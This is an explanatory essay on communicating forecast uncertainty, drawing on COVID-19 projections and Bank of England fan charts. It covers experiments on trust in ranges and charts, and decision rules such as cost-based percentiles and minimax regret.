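Central banks face a similar choice between intervals and scenarios. From 1996 the Bank of England published its inflation forecast as a fan chart, with shaded bands that widen over time. In the later version, the darkest band was meant to contain inflation 30% of the time and the whole fan 90% of the time. The Bank based the width of the fan on its past forecasting errors, as IHME did from April 2020, and then adjusted it by judgement.

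In November 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at about 5% the following spring. It reached 11.1% in October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices. The Bank then asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In April 2024 he recommended that it drop the fan charts and publish alternative scenarios alongside its central forecast. He thought the Bank could more directly explain most of what the charts conveyed. In May 2025 the Bank described one scenario in which weak demand lowered inflation and another in which wage and price pressures lasted longer.

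A fan chart shows how likely high inflation is but not what would cause it. A scenario describes a possible cause, so readers can watch for signs of it. The Bank's forecasts were also conditional on interest rates following the path that financial markets expected. The Bank sets the main rate itself, so it needs a projection for each option, as a state governor does, and widening the fan around a single path cannot provide that.

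The comparison also suggests keeping a central forecast. Bernanke wanted scenarios to supplement the Bank's main forecast, not to replace it. Someone negotiating a pay rise cannot control interest rates and needs to know what inflation will probably be.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The British worst cases are a strong argument for giving scenarios probabilities. "Reasonable worst case" doesn't specify a probability, so ministers could assume it meant one chance in a thousand, and newspaper readers could assume it meant an even chance. If the advisers had given the highest curve in October a probability of 5%, for example, it would have been harder to mistake for a forecast and harder to dismiss. Probabilities would also make modellers more accountable, because nobody can show that a modeller was overconfident about a scenario unless the modeller said how likely it was.

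*Chapter 5* takes the opposite view, advising that "Modelling is not forecasting" and that models are most useful for "what if" questions. Its strongest reason is that the results depend on government policy and public behaviour, which affect each other. To give a scenario a probability, epidemiologists would have to predict the decisions of the ministers they advise. Publishing an estimate could also change the decision. If modellers announced an 80% chance that a governor would reopen in May, her opponents might mobilise, or she might conclude that everyone had already accepted the reopening.

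Assigning probabilities to scenarios is also technically difficult. The chance that vaccination will reach exactly 70%, or that R will be exactly 0.8, is practically zero. A probability makes sense only for a range, such as an R between 0.7 and 0.9, so modellers would have to divide all the possibilities into ranges instead of picking a few illustrative values.

Modellers still make these judgements when they refuse to give any probabilities. IHME predicted how governors would behave when it set its threshold of 8 deaths per million, and it expressed a view about likelihood when it called one scenario "plausible" and another the worst case. The modellers who chose to leave a mild Omicron out of their scenarios also affected how readers saw the risk.

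A compromise is to give probabilities only for what the decision-maker cannot control. In the example for April 2020, a governor decides whether to lift the orders, but not how well people obey them. A modeller could leave her decision open and give wide obedience a probability of 30% and partial obedience 70%, based on surveys and phone data. The expected toll if every state kept its orders would then be 0.3 × 63,000 + 0.7 × 92,000, or about 83,000, compared with 138,000 if they lifted them. A hospital does need to predict the governor's decision, and could use its own estimate to combine the two figures.

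In spring 2021, British modellers used scenarios without assigning them probabilities. Before each step in lifting the lockdown, they used at least three models to project hospital admissions and deaths for several values of R. After the step, officials compared new data with the projections to see which scenario the epidemic was following, and could delay the next step if it was a bad one. *Chapter 5* counts this among the most useful modelling of the pandemic. It worked because the government had left several weeks between steps, whereas a hospital that had to order ventilators in March 2020 could not wait to see which scenario came true.

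## What experiments show about words, numbers and graphs

Many scientists, officials and journalists leave uncertainty out of forecasts because they fear that admitting it will make the public trust them less. Researchers have tested this fear, mostly on volunteers recruited online. It seems exaggerated when the uncertainty is given as a numerical range, but partly justified when it is described in vague words.

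### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

The main evidence comes from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in Britain and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, participants read a short text about unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some read only a point estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the number could be "somewhat higher or lower". On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.5 with the point estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence.

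The next table pools the four online experiments and gives each fall in trust as a number of standard deviations. A fall of 1 would equal the typical spread of individual answers.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Fall in trust in the number | Fall in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate with a range | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Point estimate with a sentence | 0.55 | 0.21 |

A fall of 0.15 is small. Suppose we pick at random one reader who saw the range and one who saw only the point estimate. If answers follow a normal distribution, the reader who saw only the point estimate will trust the number more about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For a fall of 0.55, the figure is about 65%.

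Forecasters should want a small loss of trust in the number, because someone who learns that a projected 60,000 deaths could turn out to be 140,000 should rely less on the 60,000. The more serious danger is that people stop trusting the institution, and giving a range had almost no effect on that trust.

The sentence may have done more damage because it left readers to imagine how wrong the number could be. In the first experiment, those who read it gave the number an average uncertainty score of 5.8, compared with 4.8 for those who saw the range and 4.1 for those who saw only the point estimate. Milder wording, "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000", did not make readers think the number was more uncertain. A newspaper that wrote "an estimated 60,000 deaths" would probably have conveyed no doubt.

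In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues showed some people a range half as wide as the original and others a range twice as wide. The width made no clear difference to how uncertain they thought the number was. Few people know how precise an unemployment figure normally is, so they could not tell a wide range from a narrow one. Readers of a death projection are in the same position unless the forecaster explains what the width means, so wider intervals alone might not have solved IHME's problem.

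A very wide range did not measurably reduce trust in the number either, as long as the range followed the point estimate. In the third experiment, a news article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. That is about 85% in either direction, which is comparable to IHME's March range of 38,000 to 162,000 around 81,000. Trust fell when the article gave the range alone or wrote "±99,000".

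In the BBC experiment, some readers of a real article saw that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. The readers had chosen to take part, and about three-quarters were men. Admitting uncertainty did not increase trust in any of the five experiments, so the reasons to do it are honesty and better decisions.

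Later studies mostly agree. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. A second study, on projected COVID-19 figures, found only a minimal effect. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025) reports trials in Norway and the United States in which people read about research on wearing glasses to avoid COVID-19. Adding a margin of error made one version of the Norwegian text seem less trustworthy, while the effect in the United States was smaller and could have been due to chance. The margin of error also made participants less likely to say they would wear glasses during a surge. That is a reasonable response to weak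 evidence, but it gives a government that wants people to comply a motive to hide uncertainty.

Averages can also hide disagreement among readers. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), 25% to 49% of participants in several older studies saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

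Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), who work for the Canadian government, review the wider evidence in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*. In one study they describe, which resembles the situation of spring 2020, people in Spain read about an imaginary outbreak of a new influenza. They trusted the health ministry less when its director admitted uncertainty, even if he added that nobody ever has perfect knowledge of a health risk. In another study, participants read that COVID-19 vaccines worked less well than a government representative had told them. They lost trust in the representative, but less so if the first message had admitted uncertainty.

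The vaccine study is directly relevant to IHME, which cut its projection to 60,000 and then more than doubled it within weeks. If the result carries over to forecasts, an institute that stresses its uncertainty early may lose a little trust at first but keep more when it revises its projection. But IHME published new ranges many times, and Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on whether repeatedly admitting uncertainty erodes trust.

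### One word, many probabilities

In mid-May 2020, the White House task force thought a resurgence before the autumn was unlikely. One official might take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and another a 30% chance. If a resurgence would kill 50,000 people, the expected death toll is 2,500 for the first official and 15,000 for the second. Both could accept a report that calls a resurgence unlikely but disagree about whether to prepare for one.

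Research summarised by van der Bles and colleagues has found that people mean considerably different things by words such as "likely". The word contains no number, so readers supply one from their own habits and the context. "Rain is likely" may suggest a lower probability in a desert than on a wet coast, because listeners consider how often it rains in each place. A patient may also take a "likely" side effect more seriously if it is a stroke than if it is a headache, because the stakes are higher.

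Some organisations use a verbal probability scale, which assigns each word a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. British intelligence analysts use "likely" for 55% to 75%. An event with an 85% probability is therefore "likely" in a climate report but too probable for that word in an intelligence assessment. A scale makes writers consistent with one another, but it helps only readers who remember it.

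The simplest remedy is to print the number beside the word, as in "a resurgence before the autumn is unlikely (10% to 30%)". *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (2026), which covers information for doctors and patients, recommends this because readers then interpret the words more consistently. Numbers also leave some room for interpretation. In one study cited by van der Bles and colleagues, Americans' views on climate change and gun laws influenced which values within a range they thought most probable. An optimist and a pessimist can focus on different ends of IHME's April interval of 34,063 to 140,381 deaths.

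### How readers judge a forecast chart

Most people saw IHME's projections as a curve with a shaded band. *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* (Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of such charts in October and December 2020. The 2,549 participants, in California and New York, saw charts of the latest COVID-19 deaths in their own state. Some charts added a forecast, shown as a single line, a 50% or 95% interval, or separate lines from three, six or all 35 models in the set. Before and after seeing the charts, participants rated the risk to themselves and to healthy adults aged 22 and 78 on scales from 1 to 7.

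In December, when deaths in California were rising, the chart with six separate forecasts raised the ratings there by 0.41 points, while the other charts raised them by 0.19 to 0.26. In October, the six forecasts raised them by only 0.13, the same as a chart with no forecast, so showing several models did not have a consistent advantage. A 50% interval hardly changed the ratings in October.

The vertical axis mattered more at that time. Weekly deaths in California were falling, and a chart of weekly deaths had little effect on how people judged the risk. A chart of total deaths to date, drawn from the same data, made them think the risk was higher. By December weekly deaths were rising too, and both kinds of chart made people think the risk was higher. People were apparently responding to the slope of the line. Since a running total can never fall, it may alarm readers even when an epidemic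 is almost over.

Nobody knows what the correct risk ratings would have been, so a larger increase in the ratings does not show that readers were better informed. An official who chose the six-model chart because it frightened people more would be using the forecast to persuade them. The experiment also does not show whether people would have acted differently.

Lace Padilla's group then studied trust in three experiments with 1,299 Americans, reported in *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022). Participants rated the trustworthiness of charts of forecast deaths on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, they trusted the chart with a 95% interval most, a single median line next and two separate forecasts least. Trust rose with the number of forecasts and levelled off at between six and nine. In the second experiment, the forecasts were closer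 together, and adding more did not clearly increase trust unless the chart also included an extreme best or worst case.

The participants also said whether they expected deaths to rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks. Deaths fell by about a third. People who had seen the 95% interval or the single median line were among the least likely to predict the fall, yet they rarely said they were unsure. In the second experiment, only 5 of 99 people were unsure after seeing the interval, which was the most trusted chart, compared with 49 of 99 after seeing two forecasts that disagreed.

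This was an imperfect test of how well they read the charts. If the median forecast was roughly level, someone who read it correctly would have answered "stay the same" and been marked wrong. Both experiments also used forecasts from a single week, when deaths fell. The charts that did well might have done badly in another week.

The third experiment avoids these problems. Padilla and colleagues showed 800 people the same chart, but told different groups that its shaded band was a 25%, 50%, 95% or 99% interval.

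| Label on the band | Average trust (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| 25% | 51 |
| 50% | 53 |
| 95% | 70 |
| 99% | 67 |

The label should have made a large difference to how people read the forecast. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the centre, and a 25% interval only 0.32. A band correctly labelled "25%" would therefore have to be about six times as wide to be correctly labelled "95%". Participants trusted the chart labelled "25%" about 20 points less and did not clearly distinguish between 25% and 50%.

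Trust need not follow the percentage, although Padilla and colleagues found it worrying that people trusted the 25% interval so much. A forecaster whose 25% intervals contain the outcome about 25% of the time is honest, and readers can trust her as long as they understand how little she is claiming. The danger is a false label, such as IHME's. On 1 April 2020, IHME labelled its intervals for the next day's deaths "95%", but they contained the reported deaths in only 24% of states, so "25%" would have been close to the truth. In this experiment, the 95% label alone raised trust by about 20 points.

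### How a day-by-day band hides the peak

Even an accurate uncertainty band can mislead if the forecaster calculates it separately for each day. The usual method is to simulate many possible epidemics, rank their values for 1 May, mark the middle 50% or 95%, and repeat this for each following day. *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) explains why this method can mislead.

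Suppose a hospital could face one of three equally likely epidemics, identical except for the week in which they peak. The table shows weekly admissions for each, the median of the three values, and a band for the middle 50%.

| Week | Early peak | Middle peak | Late peak | Median | 50% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 50 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 to 250 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 400 | 250 to 700 |
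| 4 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 | 400 | 400 to 700 |
| 5 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 | 250 to 700 |
| 6 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 50 to 250 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 to 50 |

All three possible epidemics peak at 1,000 admissions a week, so the height of the peak is certain. But the median curve reaches only 400, and the top of the band only 700. A manager who prepared for the top of the band would be 300 places short at the peak in all three cases. The median curve stays at 400 for three weeks and matches none of the possible epidemics.

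The band is a reasonable estimate of how many patients will arrive in week 4, but the manager wants to know how many will arrive in the worst week, whenever that is. In any given week only one of the three epidemics is at its peak, so the calculation treats a peak as an extreme value and trims it.

The same band exaggerates the uncertainty about the total. Its lower limits add up to 1,000 admissions and its upper limits to 2,700, although each epidemic brings exactly 2,000. This problem arises in charts of daily or weekly numbers. IHME's interval for total deaths did not have it, because the institute added up each simulated curve before taking the middle 95%.

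A 95% band usually hides less of the peak than a 50% band because it cuts off less, but the effect can still be large in real forecasts. Juul and colleagues examined 500 simulated curves of hospital admissions from Denmark's official modelling, based on the assumption that Danes would stop distancing. Only a quarter of the curves can be above the 75th percentile, the top of the 50% band, on any given day, but 67% of them were above it on the day each one peaked. The figure was 54% with moderate distancing and 38% with the most favourable assumptions.

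The researchers propose ranking whole curves instead of single days. A computer picks some curves at random, marks the area between their highest and lowest values on each day, and gives a point to every curve that stays inside this area from start to finish. After many rounds, the curves with the most points are the most typical, and the chart shows the area covered by the most typical 50% or 90% of curves. Because these are complete curves, their peaks remain visible. In the hospital example, any area that covers even one complete curve reaches 1,000.

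Forecasters can also count the simulations in which a dangerous event occurs. If half the curves include at least 20 days in a row with 300 or more new patients, the event's probability under the model is 50%. Many readers would need only two separate intervals, one for the height of the peak and one for its date.

Juul and colleagues did not test whether people understand these charts better. Different ways of ranking the curves give different bands, and no ranking can add possibilities that the model leaves out, such as the slow declines missing from IHME's March curves.

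### What officials say they want

Few researchers have consulted the people who used forecasts in government. For *Visual preferences for communicating modelling*, Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 people in 12 countries and Hong Kong. Fifteen were modellers, and the other 12 were policymakers or scientific advisers, some of them very senior.

Almost everyone wanted simple graphs, usually a line with the past on the left and the future on the right. Advisers in New Zealand complained of "crayon diagrams", with bands so wide they looked drawn in crayon. Decision-makers in Hong Kong and mainland China found wide intervals confusing and asked for estimates they could act on. One interviewee warned that non-modellers always see a graph as a prediction. Much of the British press read the October 2020 chart that way.

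Many modelling teams stopped showing a central line because officials concentrated on its exact values. Modellers in New Zealand settled on showing 10 to 15 individual simulated curves, chosen more or less at random, and Australian modellers did something similar. Interviewees said officials then understood how much the epidemic might vary. This format also avoids the flaw in day-by-day bands because each curve keeps its own peak.

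In South Korea, by contrast, officials could not interpret charts with several estimates during the Delta wave and asked, "We are going up or going down?" For the Omicron wave, the modellers gave them a single best estimate. That would have worried critics of IHME, since officials using its model had focused on the central number of 60,000. No format suited every government, and interviews about what people liked cannot show which charts led to better decisions.

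Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026) surveyed a wider group for *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*. They enrolled 143 people from 46 countries between September 2024 and March 2025, and interviewed 13. They asked respondents what had given them confidence in epidemic forecasts during the pandemic. The table shows how many chose the explicit presentation of uncertainty, with a 95% interval for each share, calculated as if the respondents were a random sample.

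| Income level of country | Chose explicit uncertainty | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18 of 25 | 72% | 52% to 86% |
| Upper-middle | 10 of 12 | 83% | 55% to 95% |
| Lower-middle | 12 of 35 | 34% | 21% to 51% |
| Low | 3 of 13 | 23% | 8% to 50% |

Only 85 of the 143 people answered this question. The groups are too small to show whether low-income and lower-middle-income countries differ, but the gap between the two richer groups and the two poorer ones is too large to be due to chance alone.

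The respondents were not a random sample, however. Christen and colleagues recruited them through professional networks, social media and a modelling conference, so people close to modellers are probably over-represented. The intervals in the table do not account for this kind of error, and neither did IHME's March intervals.

Officials in poorer countries were choosing what gave them confidence, and many valued other things more than uncertainty ranges, such as knowing the modellers' earlier work. They had also received such ranges less often, so the result does not mean that they dislike honesty about uncertainty. Thirteen of 50 respondents in lower-middle-income countries said they had not understood the modelling methods, compared with 1 of 33 in high-income countries. A range is unlikely to reassure someone who has never been able to ask what it means. In the interviews, people from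 poorer countries put more weight on who had made the forecast and whether an expert was there to explain it.

### From volunteers to ministers

The large experiments used members of the public, who saw a text or chart once and had nothing at stake. A minister may see a new version every week and can ask an adviser to explain it, which should help, but may also have an election to win or a promise to defend. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people's opinions on immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures, although these volunteers did not have to defend a migration policy.

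Expertise does not necessarily solve the problem. Padilla and colleagues cite research in which published scientists in psychology, neuroscience and medicine misread confidence intervals. Even for the public, researchers know little about how people combine forecasts that disagree, according to *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (2026).

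Tests on professionals have been very small. In *International COVID-19 mortality forecast visualization* (2021), Akre, Liu and colleagues asked eight public health professionals to act as an adviser in Brazil and estimate deaths eight weeks ahead, using a website that compares forecasts. The professionals found the site easy to use, but the researchers did not report whether it improved the estimates.

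The experiments measured trust, perceived risk and simple predictions, not policy decisions. A president could trust a forecasting institute and understand its interval, but still plan for the lower end because he prefers it.

The experiments also differ from government practice, where a senior official often hears a forecast from an adviser who has turned the chart into a few sentences. Hadley and colleagues call this step "re-translation". A senior health official in Iceland told Christen and colleagues that decision-makers wanted to know whether things would be "twice as bad, half as bad, or about the same". Researchers could test re-translation by randomly assigning advisers different charts, having each adviser brief a colleague, and recording what the colleague decides. Ministers have little time for such studies, but Christen and colleagues suggest including similar research in the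 simulation exercises that governments and the World Health Organization already run.

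## From an interval to a decision

In April 2020, IHME told hospital planners that they would want to plan for the higher values in its ranges. How far up the range a planner should go depends on how much worse it is to lack a bed than to have an empty one. Once she has weighed those two outcomes, the width of the interval affects how many beds she should prepare.

### Why the middle number is the wrong target

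Suppose a missing bed does nine times as much harm as an idle one. A planner has prepared q beds and is considering one more. If patients need more than q beds, the extra bed saves 9 units of cost. If they don't, it stands idle and wastes 1 unit. Let F(q) be the probability that patients will need q beds or fewer. The extra bed is worth preparing as long as:

9 × (1 − F(q)) > 1 × F(q)

This is true until F(q) reaches 0.9. She should therefore prepare for the 90th percentile, the number of beds that has a 90% chance of being enough. The general rule is:

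percentile to prepare for = shortage cost / (shortage cost + idle cost)

If a missing bed and an unused bed are equally bad, she should prepare for the median. If a missing bed is 39 times as bad, the rule gives 39/40, or the 97.5th percentile, which is the upper end of a 95% interval.

In March, IHME estimated that American hospitals would be 64,175 beds short at the peak, with an interval from 7,977 to 251,059. Those three numbers do not include a 90th percentile, so the planner has to assume a distribution. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the shortage follows a normal distribution, suits such a lopsided interval. Its two parameters follow from the bounds:

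μ = (ln 7,977 + ln 251,059) / 2 ≈ 10.71

σ = (ln 251,059 − ln 7,977) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.88

The 90th percentile is exp(μ + 1.28σ), or about 138,000 beds. The distribution and the costs are illustrative, although the fitted distribution's mean of about 66,000 is close to IHME's estimate.

Suppose an overconfident modeller reports half the true spread, so that σ is 0.44. The interval shrinks to between 18,900 and 106,000, and the 90th percentile falls to about 79,000. A planner who trusts this interval will prepare about 60,000 fewer beds than one who uses the wider distribution. The next table shows the average loss from four plans if the wider distribution is correct, counting an idle bed as 1 and a missing bed as 9.

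| Beds prepared | Reason for the number | Chance of a shortage | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | IHME's point estimate | 34% | 228,000 |
| 79,000 | 90th percentile with the spread halved | 26% | 199,000 |
| 138,000 | 90th percentile with the full spread | 10% | 161,000 |
| 251,000 | Upper end of the interval | 2.5% | 215,000 |

The planner who trusts the narrow interval thinks she is accepting a 10% chance of a shortage, but the chance is 26%. False precision does harm here because a shortage is much worse than a surplus. If they were equally bad, halving the spread would not change how many beds she should prepare, since both distributions have the same median of about 45,000. A shortage is still not bad enough to justify preparing for the upper end, because so many beds would probably stand empty.

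In April, *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* cut IHME's estimate of the peak shortage to 9,079 beds, with an interval from 253 to 61,937. The new estimate was just inside the March interval but far below the halved one. If that estimate was right, a planner with 138,000 beds would have had about 129,000 too many, and the overconfident plan would have been cheaper. This one result does not refute the rule, because a planner who follows it expects to have spare beds nine times out of ten.

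In practice, the cost of an idle bed is not constant. A hospital can free its first beds cheaply by postponing operations, but later ones may require a field hospital. If each idle bed beyond the first 60,000 costs 3 units instead of 1, the rule for those beds gives 9/(9 + 3), or the 75th percentile, so the planner should stop at about 81,000.

### Sharing out a fixed supply

A national total is also of limited use to a hospital in New York if the spare beds are in Ohio. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) studied how to divide a fixed supply among several places. The best division gives every place the same forecast probability of having enough. The researchers then judge the forecast by the shortages under that division that a planner with perfect foresight would have prevented.

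In one of their examples, a planner has 10 units for two places, and the forecast leads her to send 2 to the first and 8 to the second. The places turn out to need 1 and 10, so two units of need go unmet. One of these was unavoidable because the supply was one unit short, so the forecast scores 1 for the other. Doubling both predictions would have led to the same division and the same score. For this decision, the forecaster needs to get the places' relative needs right, but not the total.

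Gerding and colleagues applied the allocation score to forecasts of US hospital admissions during the first Omicron wave, assuming a supply of 15,000 units. For 3 January 2022, the model with the second-best weighted interval score had the third-worst allocation score of the ten models. Another model's forecasts were generally too low, yet they led to the best allocation. Over 13 weeks, allocations based on the Forecast Hub's ensemble left an average avoidable unmet need of 389, compared with 464 when the supply was divided by population. No individual model did better than dividing by population. The allocations were hypothetical, but the results suggest that general accuracy is not enough reason to choose a forecast for a particular decision.

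### How often, how far and for how long

Governments also choose between policies that change how many patients arrive. Wiggins, Varughese and colleagues (2025), in *The decision uncertainty toolkit*, give modellers a set of charts and a single measure for comparing such policies. The measure is based on a decision threshold, the level of an outcome at which a different action becomes the right one. In their example, the threshold is a hospital capacity of 750 patients.

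The modeller runs the model many times with different parameters. For each run, she adds up the number of patients above capacity on every day, and then averages the totals over all the runs:

expected risk = (1/N) × Σₙ Σₜ max(Oₙₜ − Dₜ, 0)

Here N is the number of runs, Oₙₜ is the number of patients in run n on day t, and Dₜ is the capacity on that day. With a capacity of 750, a run with 700, 800 and 760 patients on three successive days contributes 0 + 50 + 10 = 60. If the only other run never goes above 750, it contributes 0, and the expected risk is (60 + 0) / 2 = 30 patient-days above capacity.

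Wiggins and colleagues compare closing schools with requiring masks over 200 days, using 1,727 runs for each. They adapted the numbers from earlier work to illustrate the method, so the results are not evidence about schools or masks.

| Measure | Closing schools | Requiring masks | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that exceed capacity | 49% | 53% | Schools |
| Average peak number of patients | 767 | 781 | Schools |
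| Upper end of the 95% interval for the peak | 1,533 | 1,452 | Masks |
| Expected risk | 3,862 | 3,267 | Masks |

An official who considers only how often the hospital will overflow would close the schools, but overflows are shorter and smaller under the mask policy. Dividing the expected risk by the share of runs that exceed capacity gives about 7,900 patient-days per overflow with closed schools and 6,200 with masks.

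The example also shows the error that comes from averaging the peaks before calculating the excess over capacity. The paper gives the mean excess with closed schools as 17 patients, which is the average peak of 767 minus the capacity of 750. If two equally likely epidemics peak at 500 and 1,000 patients, the average peak is 750, so this method gives an excess of zero. But the first epidemic stays within capacity and the second exceeds it by 250 patients, so the average excess is 125.

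Expected risk is the same for a guaranteed excess of 10 patients as for an even chance of 0 or 20, and the same for one extra patient over 100 days as for ten extra patients over 10 days. But many hospitals could fit in one more patient for months and still be unable to cope with a sudden influx. Wiggins and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest also calculating the measure for a second, higher threshold, such as 1,000 patients. They advise against using the measure alone.

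They recommend reporting each policy's risk as a change from doing nothing, which makes it easier to understand. The reductions are 91.5% for closing schools and 92.8% for masks. These look almost identical, but the remaining risk is 15% lower with masks, so an official should see both the reduction and the remaining risk. She also has to weigh what these figures leave out, such as the harm school closures do to children.

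No such measure can include a future that the model cannot produce, such as a summer resurgence in IHME's March model.

### Incredible certitude

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on weak data and unsupported assumptions. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2020) applied the term to epidemic models and named IHME's and Imperial College's as especially influential. He complained that modellers had done little to check whether their models were realistic or to quantify their many uncertainties.

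The charge is partly unfair to IHME, which did publish intervals. But Manski also applies the term to "wishful extrapolation", which means using untenable assumptions to extend a result beyond the data. Projecting the end of the American epidemic from Wuhan's curve fits that description, even if the projection has an interval.

In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), Manski restates his general principle that stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions. He recommends starting with assumptions that almost everyone accepts, finding the range of answers they allow, and only then showing how much each stronger assumption narrows it. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he adds that a decision-maker need not pick one of several theories that fit the data equally well. For IHME in March 2020, this would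 have meant keeping several possible shapes for the decline in deaths and giving the planner all of them.

In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), Manski also points out that someone who acts as if one projection were true has no reason to pay for more information or to spread the risk over several policies, though both can be sensible. For example, an official who was sure that 60,000 people would die would see no value in testing a random sample of the population to find out how far the virus had spread.

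### Choosing without probabilities

The cost rule and the expected-risk formula both need probabilities. When nobody can defend a set of probabilities, Manski favours the minimax-regret rule. An option's regret is how much more it costs than the best option in the same scenario. The planner finds each option's largest regret across the scenarios and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

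Suppose a governor in May 2020 has three options, and the virus may recede or rebound. The losses below are invented and combine deaths with economic harm.

| Option | Cost if the virus recedes | Cost if it rebounds | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the orders | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| Lift them in stages | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| Keep the orders | 50 | 60 | 40 |

If the virus recedes, the best option costs 10, and lifting the orders in stages has a regret of 20. If the virus rebounds, the best option costs 60, and lifting them in stages has a regret of 10. Its largest regret is therefore 20, lower than the largest regret of either other option, so the governor lifts the orders in stages.

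Under a more cautious rule, she would minimise the largest cost instead and keep the orders, because their worst result is 60. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain that this rule has a weakness. If every option does badly in one disastrous scenario, the planner will choose whichever is slightly less bad there, even if it is much worse in every other scenario. Using regret avoids this because regret depends only on the differences between options.

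But the governor's choice also depends on options she rejects. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth option, sealing off cities as in Wuhan, which costs 90 if the virus recedes and 25 if it rebounds. The lowest cost in a rebound is now 25 instead of 60, so the largest regrets become 75 for lifting the orders, 45 for lifting them in stages, 40 for keeping them, and 80 for sealing off cities. The governor rejects the new option, but she now keeps the orders instead of lifting them in stages. If she had given each scenario a 50% probability and minimised the average cost, she would have lifted the orders in stages with or without the fourth option.

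The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. Manski replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that ignoring rejected options is not a virtue in itself. He also points out that the rule always has a solution that no other option beats, where beating it means being at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. This does not help the governor choose between keeping the orders and lifting them in stages, because neither beats the other in this sense.

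The problem has a limit under a weaker condition in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), which lets a new option change the choice among the old ones only if the new option would be strictly the best in some scenario. Sealing off cities qualifies because it would be the best response to a rebound. An adviser who wanted to steer the governor would therefore have to invent an option that looked like the best choice in at least one scenario. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a contract could do something similar.

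The choice of scenarios matters even more. Suppose someone adds a severe rebound, in which the original three options lead to losses of 200, 140 and 90. The largest regret for lifting the orders in stages rises to 50, and the governor again keeps the orders. She would do so even if the chance of a severe rebound were one in a million, because the rule does not use probabilities.

Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner is choosing a single quantity, at most two scenarios determine the result. In the example of the hospital beds, those are the two ends of the range. The planner balances the regret of having too many beds against the regret of having too few:

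q − 7,977 = 9 × (251,059 − q)

This gives about 227,000 beds, compared with 138,000 when she used the lognormal distribution. If she raised the top of the range to 400,000, the answer would rise to about 361,000. With minimax regret she doesn't have to invent probabilities, but she must justify the most extreme scenarios on her list.

The governor can often avoid both difficulties by stating only what she is sure of. Anderson and Zachary discuss decision rules that allow for any probabilities within stated limits. She might be sure, for example, that a severe rebound is no more likely than an ordinary one. The highest average regret consistent with that judgement is 75 for lifting the orders, 30 for lifting them in stages and 40 for keeping them, so she would lift them in stages after all.

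Manski proposed trying different COVID-19 policies in different places and shifting towards whichever worked better. This limits the damage from a wrong choice and produces evidence. It works less well for an infectious disease than for most policy problems, because people carry the virus from a state that reopens into one that has not. Manski also notes that American states chose their policies for their own reasons and not at random, which makes their results harder to compare.

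### Can an honest interval be too wide to use?

When Manski presented some of his early work on ranges at a conference in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Manski accepts this for some purposes. Officials who divide money among the states by population, for instance, must agree on one population figure for each, though they need not believe it is exact.

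Many decisions depend only on whether the outcome will fall above or below a threshold. IHME's March interval for the bed shortage was very wide, but all of it was above zero. A planner who accepted the interval knew that hospitals should start adding beds, even though she did not know how many they would need.

Manski and the economist Francesca Molinari calculated even wider intervals for the share of people who had caught the virus. Suppose a state has tested 2% of its people and 40% of the tests were positive. The infection rate is 0.8% if nobody else has been infected, and 40% if untested people are infected as often as tested people. Manski and Molinari assumed that the true rate was between these extremes and allowed for tests that missed infections. Their interval for Illinois on 24 April 2020 was 0.4% to 52.5%.

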